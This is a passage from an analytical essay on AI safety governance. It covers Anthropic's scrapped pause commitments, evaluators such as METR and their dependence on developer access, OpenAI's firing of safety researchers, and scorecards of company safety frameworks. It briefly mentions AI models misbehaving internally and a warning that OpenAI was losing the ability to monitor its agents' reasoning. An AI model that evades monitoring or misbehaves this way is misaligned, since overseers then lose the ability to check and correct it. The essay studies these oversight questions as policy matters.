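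The grey zone is a problem for Christiano's estimate that very good RSPs could reduce risk tenfold. In a comment on *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, he explained that the figure reflected the chance of getting significant evidence of danger before a catastrophe. The inconclusive weapons case suggests that a test can be sensitive enough to justify precautions without being convincing enough to win support for a long pause. But one case doesn't show that significant evidence will never come, and Christiano was thinking of much better tests than anyone had.

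### Whether if-then commitments wasted the field's effort

Habryka thought the endorsements had done damage well beyond Anthropic. In a comment under Karnofsky's account, he recalled that people in AI safety had faced a choice about three years earlier. They could tell officials that AI progress was already too fast and ask for rules that slowed it immediately, or they could ask companies and governments to promise to act if certain dangers appeared.

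He wrote that most of the field's resources went into seeking such promises. Groups such as METR and Apollo Research would develop tests to provide the "ifs", and people in companies and governments would work on the "thens". When pressed, he said his impression was that around 60% of talent and funding moved to plans of this kind. He concluded that "if-then commitments are dead", arguing that no company or country had really signed up and that the few that did anything similar had come to regret it.

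Karnofsky agreed that there was less political will to slow AI down than he had hoped, and that some of the original hopes for RSPs now looked untenable. But he thought this was even worse news for people campaigning for an immediate pause. He had seen virtually no interest in limiting the size of training runs, and more in rules based on testing. He also thought a global pause in 2023 would have been worse than pausing at the point the original RSP implied, because researchers would have lost chances to study AI safety for almost no reduction in risk.

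He also disputed the history, saying that interest in testing began before if-then commitments, that testing had always attracted more resources, and that tests had other uses. He believed most people in AI safety worked on neither testing nor if-then commitments.

Habryka answered that he had not been proposing a sudden pause in 2023. He had in mind measures such as making developers liable for harm, stopping data centre construction, or requiring licences. He pointed out that California's SB 1047 had included liability and that Senator Bernie Sanders and others in Congress had called for a moratorium on data centres. Above all, he thought people should have been telling policymakers directly that AI might cause human extinction.

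In her reply, Beth Barnes explained METR's aim of informing the world and said that it had not taken much experienced technical talent from the field. She thought that only two or three of its staff had previously worked full-time on technical AI safety. Another forum user listed 13 people at METR, including Barnes, who had earlier connections with the field. Barnes went through the list and argued that most had not held full-time technical safety jobs, though she admitted that she had overstated her original claim. For comparison, she named 30 people at Anthropic who had held such jobs.

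Barnes and her critics were partly counting different things. Habryka replied that he had never meant only technical researchers, and that he considered people with general, entrepreneurial or communication skills more valuable. He agreed that METR had absorbed fewer people than Anthropic or OpenAI, but said many had joined those companies to work on RSPs and similar commitments.

On the evidence participants in the discussion gave, Habryka is right that the promises failed as promises. The most prominent one is gone, and none of the laws that followed requires a pause of the kind he describes. His claim about wasted talent is weaker. Nobody in the discussion had a count for the whole field, and some of the work he assigns to the failed plan is still useful. METR's tests, for example, informed its 2026 reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, in which METR could publish an independent opinion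 regardless of what Anthropic had promised to do about the results. It is also uncertain whether the same people would have persuaded governments to act by campaigning for immediate limits. One participant who disagreed with significant parts of Habryka's comment told him that his view of RSPs had held up better than their own, and promised to write about why.

### How observers judged version 3.0

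Chris Painter of METR told TIME that Anthropic believed it had to go into "triage mode" because methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with what AI could do. He took this as further evidence that society was unprepared for AI's potential catastrophic risks. He liked the emphasis on public risk reports and safety roadmaps, but worried that without a clear threshold for stopping there could be a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises slowly and no single moment causes alarm.

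METR publicly supported the idea of RSPs in 2023, so Painter's remarks, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, are the closest thing to a reassessment by one of the original endorsers. But Painter discusses the new policy and doesn't say whether METR was right to support the old approach.

GovAI's two authors, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, first reacted rather negatively to the policy but became more positive as they studied it. They had been particularly concerned that Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, because breaking the promise would have attracted public scrutiny and keeping it would have credibly shown that Anthropic thought the danger was serious. They did not expect the same effect if Anthropic admitted to unacceptable risk in a Risk Report.

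They changed their minds partly because they had never thought a pause likely. They thought Anthropic could have kept the promise either by falling behind or by using the escape clause, and that the clause would have tempted the company to argue that it was adding little risk. They preferred that Anthropic drop the promise openly and add other safeguards. They also valued the new Risk Reports because these covered models that Anthropic used only internally.

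They still had reservations, because Anthropic would set its own goals, judge its own progress and decide what to redact. They also worried that other companies might weaken their promises without becoming more open. And if the real problem was that no company could safely slow down alone, they thought Anthropic should be campaigning harder for regulation.

In February 2026 Anthropic set a roadmap goal of building, by 1 January 2027, an internal method for finding ways around its chemical and biological safeguards. The method had to be at least as good as the combined efforts of outsiders in its bug bounty programme. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company completed the goal on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run from April to September. This small test fits Karnofsky's view that a company will work hard towards a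 public goal it can realistically reach. But Anthropic assessed its own success, and the goal didn't require it to delay a product.

Other observers gave Anthropic less credit. The Center for AI Safety's AI Safety Newsletter described the change as part of a trend of frontier developers weakening their commitments as profit incentives grew. It said that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind had a robust commitment not to release AI that the developer itself assessed to be highly dangerous.

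Mowshowitz thanked Anthropic for admitting in advance that it would not keep its promises, but insisted that it had broken them and should lose trust as a result. He wrote that "the experiment is over" and that readers should treat the new policy as a statement of intent. Despite their difference in tone, GovAI and Mowshowitz both thought it better to announce the change than to leave in place a promise Anthropic did not mean to honour. GovAI mainly asked whether the new rules were useful, while Mowshowitz asked how far to believe Anthropic's next promises. A researcher could reasonably praise the Risk Reports and still refuse to rely on a new commitment from the company.

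### Who had said what would change their minds

METR had not said in 2023 what would end its support. Among the outside endorsers, Christiano came closest to doing so when he warned about RSPs that made effective regulation less likely. He didn't say what evidence would meet this condition, or by when. The condition also concerned the effect of RSPs in general, so Anthropic could remove the features he had praised without meeting it.

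Hubinger had said that his optimism depended on governments turning company policies into law. In 2026 he said that this was now extremely unlikely, and that people should therefore put less weight on the original case for RSPs. He was right to apply his own test. His conclusion is compatible with GovAI's list of laws, since those laws adopted safety frameworks but left out the mandatory stopping points his 2023 scenario depended on. However, he was an Anthropic employee, and he said this after the policy he had defended was gone.

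Mowshowitz, a critic, made one of the clearest promises. He wrote in April 2026 that if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost to itself, he would publicly admit he had been wrong about the company. Eadicicco (2026) reported on 30 November that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up.

Anthropic did this nine months after dropping its general promise to pause, which is some evidence for Karnofsky's claim that the company could act cautiously without such a promise. But the pause was in releases, and Amodei wrote the same month that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", though he did want to slow it down. Whether Mowshowitz has to admit he was wrong will depend on how long the pause lasts and what Anthropic loses by it.

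## What criticism costs in access, work and influence

Researchers who soften their criticism of a developer, or keep it private, often justify this by saying they would otherwise lose access, work or influence. If a critical article ends a tester's access to unreleased models, the public also loses whatever her later tests would have found. The justification is much weaker if developers seldom punish critics, but the evidence on how often they do is poor. It consists mainly of a few public disputes, all at OpenAI, and the experience of METR, which has criticised developers and kept its access.

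### Access as a favour

Third-party evaluators can test unreleased models only if developers let them. Because companies give this access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side", former METR employee Lawrence Chan said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026). Some testers told Axios that they had far less time with new models than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. Researchers often had to share one connection with other testers and hit its usage limit before they could finish large tests. Chan thought these problems were all "downstream" of evaluators' dependence on developers, presumably because testers can't insist on more time when their access is voluntary.

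Dependence on AI companies can affect what evaluators publish even if no company threatens them. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) cites Meredith Whittaker's 2021 argument that researchers who rely on the industry's resources feel an implicit pressure to avoid findings that might jeopardise future access. In the twelve African evaluation projects the paper studied, teams that designed their own tests without controlling the computing power, data, funding and model access had at most partial independence. This result follows partly from the paper's definition of independence, which requires that an evaluator be able to run adversarial tests without risking her access. But the definition is useful, because an evaluator may be free to publish one report and still have no assurance that she can produce another.

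Contracts can add to the pressure. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers usually grant non-public access through individually negotiated contracts, whose terms outsiders rarely see. Developers can substantially influence when an assessment takes place, what it covers and what the assessor publishes. Public information rarely shows whether someone "softened or withheld" a negative finding. The paper recommends that auditors disclose their financial relationships and work under standard terms, so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor. Some of its contributors work at METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, so they have firsthand knowledge of these arrangements and a stake in the remedies.

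METR takes no payment from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. It can afford to do this. CNBC (2026) reported that METR had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024. Its donors could even pay for the computing that developers give it for free, but only developers can give it access to their unreleased models.

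Evaluators may also hold back without anyone asking them to. In comments on the forum post *Model access for third-parties*, readers asked whether METR could complain publicly if a company denied it access to a released model with certain safeguards removed. Someone at METR, who stressed that this was partly a guess, said METR would at some point raise such a problem publicly, usually in its report on the model. If the model was unannounced, METR would probably complain to the company first. It would also tell the government if the missing access meant it could not rule out an imminent existential risk. The same person described METR as "not very adversarial" in its everyday dealings with companies and said it had options it didn't use.

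Another commenter thought evaluators should keep special access private, because other groups would otherwise pester the company for the same thing, and outsiders were "relying solely on their goodwill". A third was baffled that safety organisations were making the companies' arguments for them, since a company can easily refuse or ignore a request. The third commenter has the better argument, because sparing a company some unwanted requests is a weak reason to leave the public unsure what an evaluator was able to test.

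Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher now at METR, was once a contractor at Anthropic with employee-level access. He thought such arrangements could help outside researchers do work that requires a company's models, with fewer conflicts of interest than employees have. A critic replied that most of the conflict would remain, because people who want access have a reason to criticise less. Greenblatt agreed this was a problem for any research that depends on access, but thought that not being an employee and holding no equity still made a substantial difference. The critic concluded that they were both mostly relying on intuition and probably couldn't settle the disagreement.

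Both may be right, but about different people. Unlike an outside researcher, an employee with shares can lose a lot of money by damaging the company. But a researcher whose whole project needs one company's models may depend on that company almost as much as its staff do.

### Outsiders with no special access

Anyone can test a public model with an ordinary account, but probing it for dangerous behaviour may break the company's terms of service. The company could then close the account or threaten to sue. In March 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a safe harbour for such research, and more than a hundred people signed an open letter supporting it. The letter asked companies to promise not to take legal action against good-faith safety research or suspend researchers' accounts for it.

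Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) later supported the idea in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which California's governor had requested. They wrote that clear safe harbours for third-party evaluators could bring out more information than developers disclose themselves. Brundage and colleagues would protect only auditors who follow established practices, so that the protection doesn't excuse careless work. A safe harbour would reduce the risk for researchers who test public models, but it wouldn't give them early access to the next ones. It would also do little for researchers who lose invitations because they criticised a policy.

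In 2025, several critics of OpenAI also faced legal demands. Zeff (2025) reported in *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* that OpenAI had sent subpoenas, which are legal orders to hand over documents or give testimony, to seven nonprofits that had criticised it. OpenAI asked for communications about two of its biggest opponents, Elon Musk and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. It also asked one of the groups, Encode, about its support for SB 53, California's AI safety law.

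Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, connected the subpoenas to a lawsuit in which Musk accused the company of abandoning its nonprofit mission. Several organisations then opposed OpenAI's restructuring, and Encode filed a brief supporting Musk's case. Kwon said this raised questions about who was funding the groups and whether they were coordinating. His explanation accounts for the questions about Musk, but it doesn't explain as clearly why OpenAI needed Encode's messages about SB 53.

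Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, said OpenAI wanted to silence its critics and deter other nonprofits. His group had not received a subpoena. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote that "this doesn't seem great", and that saying so might put his whole career at risk. Many of the nonprofit leaders Zeff approached would talk only anonymously because they feared retaliation. Their fear is a drawback of criticism whatever OpenAI intended, though it doesn't prove that OpenAI meant to intimidate them.

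All seven nonprofits were outsiders, and the subpoenas took up their time and intruded on their privacy but didn't affect their access to models. The nonprofits were also involved in political or legal disputes with the company. A researcher who publishes a technical criticism of a safety policy is probably less likely to receive a subpoena, though she can't be sure the company will distinguish her criticism from such disputes.

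### Insiders on whom outsiders rely

Helen Toner worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology while serving on OpenAI's board. In October 2023 she and two colleagues published *Decoding Intentions*, a paper about how governments and companies can show that they mean what they say. The paper described Anthropic's decision to delay its chatbot Claude as a costly signal of restraint, and contrasted the delay with the "frantic corner-cutting" that OpenAI's release of ChatGPT appeared to have caused.

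The New York Times reported that Sam Altman had complained to Toner that the paper was dangerous for OpenAI, which US regulators were investigating at the time. He told colleagues that any criticism from a board member carried a lot of weight. Toner defended the paper as an academic analysis.

The board dismissed Altman the following month, then reinstated him after a staff revolt. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* summarises reports that the directors acted because he had allegedly misled them, most notably by making one director falsely believe that another, Tasha McCauley, wanted Toner removed. A later investigation found that his conduct "did not mandate removal". Toner left the board after he returned, but she had also voted to dismiss him, so nobody can say how much the paper contributed to her departure. Altman's complaint about the weight of a director's words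 also would not apply to most academics. Her case is therefore better evidence of how criticism can harm someone with power inside a company than of how it affects an ordinary outside researcher.

The dismissals of 2026 are more relevant to evaluators, since two of those dismissed had worked on an outside investigation. Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Korbak had been the technical point of contact for METR and Redwood Research when they examined internal records of the Hugging Face attack. He wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni, who had helped investigate the attack, said OpenAI accused him of "speaking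 too much to third party safety organizations". He understood this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied. Wang said OpenAI's stated reason for dismissing her was her access to an executive's email. She said she had needed the access for work and had been unable to get the IT department to remove it afterwards.

In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that talking to METR had been his job. He believed that OpenAI had dismissed him for his months of warnings that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think, rather than for his contact with METR.

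OpenAI denied that the dismissals were related to raising concerns. It said the three had broken clear rules on sensitive information, and its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what they had described. It also agreed with their recommendations, which included keeping its promise to admit outside assessors. According to KJZZ, OpenAI also said that they had violated its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. This suggests that their work with the group was at least part of the complaint.

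OpenAI didn't publish the alleged violations, saying that it generally keeps employment matters private, so outsiders can't tell whether it punished legitimate cooperation or a serious leak. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi (2026) wrote that most people outside OpenAI who discussed the case believed the researchers, but he accepted that the company might have good reasons it couldn't easily share. He also noted that Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024, says the company used a pretext to punish him for taking security concerns to the board. That dispute is a reason to distrust OpenAI's explanation, but it doesn't establish what happened in the new case.

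The dismissals can harm evaluators even if OpenAI was right. In a letter to the company, the three asked it to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. In a post quoted by CNBC, Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that someone would search their personal phones for messages to third parties. He had reason to present the effects as severe. But even an evaluator with formal access may need an engineer to tell her which records matter, and an engineer unsure of the rules may say as little as possible.

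METR declined to comment to NPR on the dismissals. It may have known too little to say anything useful, had a duty of confidentiality, or wanted to protect its relationship with OpenAI.

### METR's access after its criticism

No developer in these disputes cut off an evaluator because of a critical report, and in 2026 METR gained access to Anthropic's internal systems after criticising the company's work. In May, METR (2026) published its view that Anthropic's report on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Five months later, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and the internal access. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported that their access was broadly comparable to that of the company's risk assessment teams.

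OpenAI also kept working with METR after an embarrassing report. In August METR and Redwood published their findings on the Hugging Face attack, and in November METR was one of the four groups that signed assessment agreements with OpenAI. METR's access had also been growing at other companies. In its report on the risks of internal AI use in early 2026, METR thanked Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for giving it more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence than in previous engagements.

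So harsh technical criticism doesn't always end access. But Anthropic made its decision after Dario Amodei publicly pledged in September to admit embedded evaluators, and it might have let METR in because of that pledge, regardless of what METR had written in May. METR's criticism was also fairly easy for Anthropic to accept, because METR agreed that the risk was very low.

In November METR published a less comfortable report, on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that METR had been completely free to form its own conclusions and that many of them matched his.

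But Anthropic controlled much of what readers could see. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and might help other companies go faster. Anthropic let METR publish an unwelcome conclusion, but the public had to take much of the reasoning on trust.

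A harder test would come if METR publicly advised against releasing a model that Anthropic was determined to sell. METR is also unusually well protected, because it is well known, it doesn't need the companies' money, and Anthropic would have to explain itself if METR disappeared from its list of evaluators. A three-person group that few reporters have heard of would have less protection.

An evaluator can also keep its access but get less than it asked for. METR had proposed a broad survey of misbehaviour by OpenAI's models, including internal incidents such as the Hugging Face attack, but as thezvi points out, the first agreed assessment covers only one large training run. Balesni said that in the week he left, outside auditors were still negotiating over small improvements in their access, and none of his colleagues could explain why this was necessary after Altman's pledge. Nobody outside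 the negotiations can tell whether OpenAI was penalising METR for its August report or wanted a narrow scope from any evaluator.

### Why the known cases don't give a rate

Researchers decide whether to publish criticism partly by guessing how the company will react, so published critical reports are not a fair sample of those that people might have written. The fraction of them that led to some penalty therefore may not show how often criticism would be penalised in general.

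Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 evaluators each have a serious criticism. Fifty work with tolerant companies, which end access after 4% of critical reports, and fifty work with less tolerant companies, which end it after 60%. Everyone in the first group publishes, and two lose access. Only ten in the second group publish, and six lose access. An observer would see that eight of the 60 who published lost access, or about 13%. If all 100 had published, 32 would have lost access.

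| | Critical reports published | Evaluators who lose access | Apparent rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators publish only when it seems fairly safe | 60 | 8 | 13% |
| Everyone publishes | 100 | 32 | 32% |

The observer's figures omit the forty who said nothing. They also omit an evaluator who changes "the company has not shown this is safe" to "further evidence would be helpful" and keeps her access. Her published report might look like evidence that developers tolerate criticism.

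Public cases can also make criticism look riskier than it is. Reporters cover a dismissal or a subpoena, but not a company that renews a contract after receiving a harsh report. Without knowing how many critics had no trouble, one can't estimate the probability of trouble from three disputes at one company. To estimate the real rate, someone would need private drafts to compare with the published reports, and a record of the access requests that companies refused.

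### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Softened reports can be detected if somebody independently repeats the measurement. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan did this on a large scale in Gujarat, India, and published the results in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

Gujarat required many industrial plants to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported excessive pollution could expect to lose the customer. Researchers worked with the state regulator for two years on an experiment with 473 plants. About half the plants, chosen at random, continued under the old rules.

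For the rest, the researchers changed several things at once. They assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Other technicians repeated the measurements at some of the plants soon after the auditor's visit. In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors more for accurate reports.

Under the old rules, auditors often filed false reports. They reported that about 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, but the repeat measurements showed that about 59% did. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to report that a plant met the standard when it didn't. Plants audited under the new rules also reduced their emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations, roughly a fifth of the typical variation between plants, and the worst polluters made most of the reductions.

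The experiment is strong evidence that auditors may shade their findings when the audited company chooses and pays them, and it applies most directly to paid AI evaluators. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an auditor who publishes an unfavourable report has to ask, "Is my business going to dry up?" Anthropic is paying for Accenture's embedded evaluation itself, though it says the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Pooled funding would resemble one part of the Gujarat reform.

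It is less clear how far the result applies to a nonprofit such as METR. METR has no fee to lose, and it publishes reports under its own name for readers who may notice if it goes easy on a company, whereas the Gujarat auditors reported to a regulator and had little public reputation to protect. But METR still depends on the company inviting it back. The researchers also changed selection, payment and checking together, so their main comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing the plant's control over the fee. The 80% figure therefore doesn't measure how much more honest unpaid evaluators are than paid ones.

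AI evaluations would also be harder to check than pollution audits. A technician can return to a chimney and measure the same pollutant against a legal limit. Evaluators may reasonably disagree about whether a model's good behaviour in a test shows that it is safe, and the company can refuse to give a second team the same model. The law also required Gujarat's plants to be audited, whereas an AI developer that dislikes its evaluators can often do without them.

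### When speaking pays

A researcher who can't know the exact risk of losing access can still work out how large it would have to be to justify her silence. Let V be the value of her access, measured by the good she can do with it, and let q be the probability that criticism ends that access. If people know she never criticises the company, her access loses a share s of its value, because her reports no longer persuade anyone. Let B be the direct benefit of this criticism, such as a corrected policy or a better-informed official.

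If she speaks, she can expect B + (1 − q)V. If she stays silent and people know that she always does, she keeps (1 − s)V. Speaking therefore pays when:

B > (q − s)V

These are illustrative values, not estimates of any company's behaviour:

| Value of access (V) | Chance that criticism ends it (q) | Loss from never criticising (s) | Direct benefit needed before speaking pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3 | 0.1 | More than 2 |
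| 10 | 0.3 | 0.4 | None: speaking is already ahead by 1 |
| 30 | 0.3 | 0.1 | More than 6 |

In the second row, the researcher should speak even if her criticism achieves nothing directly. Silence would preserve her access but reduce its value by 40%, whereas the expected loss from speaking is only 30%. People who defend silence on the grounds that access is valuable often leave out s, in effect assuming that an evaluator who never criticises anyone is as useful as one who sometimes does.

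The researcher may not bear all of that loss herself. If her contract is secret, officials may go on trusting her reports, so her reputation suffers little while they make worse decisions. She should then count the harm to them as part of s. Staying silent once also does less harm than a reputation for never speaking. Someone who weighs each criticism separately can find a good reason to withhold every one and still end up with that reputation.

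The formula covers only the loss of access. A critic who also expects legal bills needs a benefit that outweighs both before speaking is worthwhile. Legal bills matter most for campaigners such as Encode, who may have no access to lose but still face a substantial bill. An employee also has to consider her job. Transformer reported, for example, that Daniel Kokotajlo said he gave up equity in OpenAI so that he could criticise it after he left.

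Access may also become much more valuable. *Model access for third-parties* uses a forecast in which, by February 2029, the best internal models multiply the speed of software research by 84, while models three months older multiply it by only nine. The paper says these figures probably exaggerate the disadvantage for outsiders, who do other kinds of work too. But if something similar happens, losing access for a few months could do a researcher far more harm than it does now. A rising V makes silence more attractive when q is greater than s, but more wasteful when s is greater than q, because the researcher is then protecting access to very powerful models while giving people less and less reason to believe what she reports about them.

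## Whether outside pressure changes what developers do

Researchers who risk their access by criticising a company presumably hope to change what it does, as do those who praise it. Both can point to policies that changed after they spoke, but companies revise their policies often and for many reasons. Crediting outside pressure with a change requires a dated demand, a later change that matches it, and a reason to think the company would not have made the change anyway.

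The last requirement is the hardest to meet. It helps if the company reversed something it had been defending, if it acted within days, or if similar companies under no pressure did not change course. The company's own explanation is useful too, though a company may credit its critics to look responsive, or deny them credit to avoid encouraging more criticism. It also matters what changed, since a company may rewrite a policy and go on treating its models as before.

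### Three scorecards

Scorecards hold many companies to the same demands on a known date, so they should be a good place to look for the effects of pressure. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored the published policies of twelve companies. Its criteria cover the poor risk management that one co-author, Siméon Campos, complained about in 2023. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) looked for public evidence that companies had kept eight promises they made to the US government from July 2023. The *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) graded companies on their conduct as well as their policies. It is published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from AI.

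| | Stelling and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 12 | 16 | 9 |
| Method | 65 weighted criteria, each scored from 0 to 100% | 30 yes-or-no indicators | 37 indicators, which seven reviewers weighed as they saw fit |
| Lowest result | 8% (Cohere) | 13% (Apple) | F (Mistral) |
| Highest result | 34% (Anthropic) | 83% (OpenAI) | C+ (Anthropic) |
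| Middle of the range | Median 18% | Mean 53% | Not given |
| Weakest area | Analysing and evaluating risk | Securing model weights | Existential safety, where no company got more than a D+ |

Stelling and colleagues gave equal weight to identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them and governing the process. Anthropic scored 26%, 21%, 41% and 49% on these, an average of 34%. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". Nine of the twelve companies scored zero for looking for risks that nobody had thought of, and the median score for measures against losing control of an AI system was 6%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, which means that much of the shortfall was in things that some competitor had already promised.

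These scores measure promises, and a company can improve its promises without changing anything else it does. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that public scoring may encourage companies to make strong commitments mainly for their reputation. They note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual report on a model's tests, although it had committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results.

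Two companies revised their frameworks during the study, and both revisions lowered some of their scores. In February 2025 xAI had committed to having outsiders test its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement immediately in an emergency. By August it said only that it "may" give outsiders fuller versions of its publications and "may notify" law enforcement. Google DeepMind replaced the names of three internal safety councils with a reference to the "appropriate governance function". It also began to allow deployment decisions to depend partly on how much risk a model added relative to competitors' models. The study found no clear justification for either company's changes. SaferAI, the nonprofit that ran the study, had been publishing company ratings since October 2024, so public scoring evidently did not stop the companies from weakening their frameworks, though they might have weakened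 them further without it.

Stelling and colleagues also argue that companies often respond to public evaluation, especially when their reputation affects recruitment or dealings with regulators. This is plausible, but they offer little support for it. None of the four works they cite is about AI companies, and one, presumably cited by mistake, is a survey of contraceptive knowledge among Nigerian adolescents.

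The White House study can't show whether its own publication changed anything, because it stopped collecting evidence in December 2024 and was published in August 2025. It also shows how easily a company can keep a promise without changing its behaviour. Fourteen companies got full scores for marking AI-generated images and audio, many because they made no models that produce either. All sixteen got the point for reporting what their models can do, which companies want to advertise anyway.

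The first seven companies to sign the commitments scored 69% on average, and the eight that signed two months later scored 44.6%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. They recommend that companies report what they did about each commitment within six months, so that people can see whether the commitments changed what they did. The existing commitments did not require such reports. Their wording was also so vague that the two people scoring each company initially disagreed on about a quarter of the indicators.

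Security of model weights was the weakest area, with eleven companies scoring zero. The abstract gives the average as 17% and the results section as 22.9%, but only 17% fits the individual scores. A low security score may also mean that a company keeps its security measures secret.

Of the eight companies graded in both the December 2025 and July 2026 editions of the AI Safety Index, four got a lower overall grade in July, three stayed the same and only Meta improved, from D to D+. The institute had added two indicators and a reviewer, so small changes may come from the grading rather than the companies' conduct. But its reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause. The institute asked Anthropic to reverse the change it had made in version 3.0 of its RSP, and can check in later editions whether Anthropic has done so.

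Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, claimed that the survey it sends to companies was "already having an impact in internal discussions". As evidence, he said in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that more than half the companies had answered, when at first there had been almost no interest. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, reported that five leading companies answered for the first time that winter. In summer 2026, five of nine answered, and xAI was among those that did not.

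Outside pressure did produce the survey answers, since no company would have filled in the questionnaire if the institute had not sent it. The answers told the public about subjects on which companies publish little, such as whistleblowing policies and the internal use of new models. But a company could improve its grade slightly just by replying, because taking part was one of the 37 indicators. Tegmark did not name a policy that any company had changed.

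A company that dislikes its grade can also reject the standard. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their models' weights, a practice that lets customers build in their own safety controls. Others can cite whichever ranking suits them. Google DeepMind scores well above Meta in the index but one percentage point below Meta in Stelling and colleagues' study, which covered only frameworks.

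Scorecards may do more by helping others apply pressure. Wang and colleagues cite Kogen's study of an older index that rated technology and telecommunications companies on users' rights. Kogen reviewed internal documents and interviewed people at 11 companies and 14 civil society groups, and concluded that the index had given social movements information they could use. If AI scorecards work the same way, a campaigner or legislator will probably get the credit for any change, and the scorecard's role will be hard to trace.

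### OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements

In May 2024 OpenAI changed course within a week of a press report. On 17 May Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that the company required departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise OpenAI or reveal that the agreement existed, and that those who refused could lose equity they had already earned.

The next day Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He said he was embarrassed by the provision that allowed this and had not known about it. On 22 May Vox published company documents that allowed OpenAI to take equity back, some with Altman's signature. By the end of that week OpenAI was telling former employees that it released them from their promises not to criticise it, except where the promise was mutual.

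This case meets the test better than any of the scorecards. The dates are close together, and OpenAI gave up something it had used pressure to obtain. Altman said staff had already been fixing the standard exit paperwork for about a month, so people who left later might have got better terms without the article. But the new paperwork would not have freed those who had already signed, and OpenAI seems unlikely to have written to them that week if nobody had exposed the agreements.

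OpenAI could also meet this demand easily, by sending some letters and no longer threatening people's equity. Neither step delayed a model or helped a competitor. Former employees could check whether they had received a letter. Few people were willing to defend the terms in public, and current staff and recruits had a financial reason to care about them. A demand to delay a profitable model would have none of these advantages.

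The release changed who could criticise OpenAI, but not how it tested or trained its models. It also did not end such agreements across the industry. Anthropic publicly acknowledged similar terms only after Oliver Habryka had exposed them, though it said it had been removing them from its standard agreements since 1 June 2024. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute was still criticising Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. Exposing OpenAI's terms also required leaked documents and former employees willing to talk. An outside researcher with only OpenAI's published safety policy could not have discovered them.

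### A list of requests to Anthropic

Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran the scorecard AI Lab Watch, tried a more cooperative approach in mid-2024. He considered Anthropic the best frontier company on safety and the one most likely to listen to him. He sent most of his requests to Zac Hatfield-Dodds, an Anthropic employee, and two weeks later published about twenty of them as *Asks for Anthropic*. He marked one of them, for a bug bounty that pays outsiders to find flaws in Anthropic's models, as "Done!"

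Several requests resemble things Anthropic did at about that time or later:

| Request in 2024 | What happened | Why the list may not have caused it |
|---|---|---|
| Start a bug bounty for model flaws, or explain the plans for one | Stein-Perlman marked it done | Anthropic had promised one more than a year earlier, and the other frontier companies had bounty programmes |
| Release everyone from non-disparagement agreements | In July 2024 Anthropic said it had been removing such terms from its standard agreements since 1 June | The removal began before Stein-Perlman posted the list, and just after OpenAI had released its own former staff |
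| Publish risk assessments at least quarterly or so | In 2026 Anthropic promised a Risk Report every three to six months | Almost two years passed, and California had begun to require safety disclosures |
| Give outside auditors good access and let them publish | In October 2026 METR staff got access like an employee's | Anthropic's chief executive had pledged this after a series of incidents across the industry |

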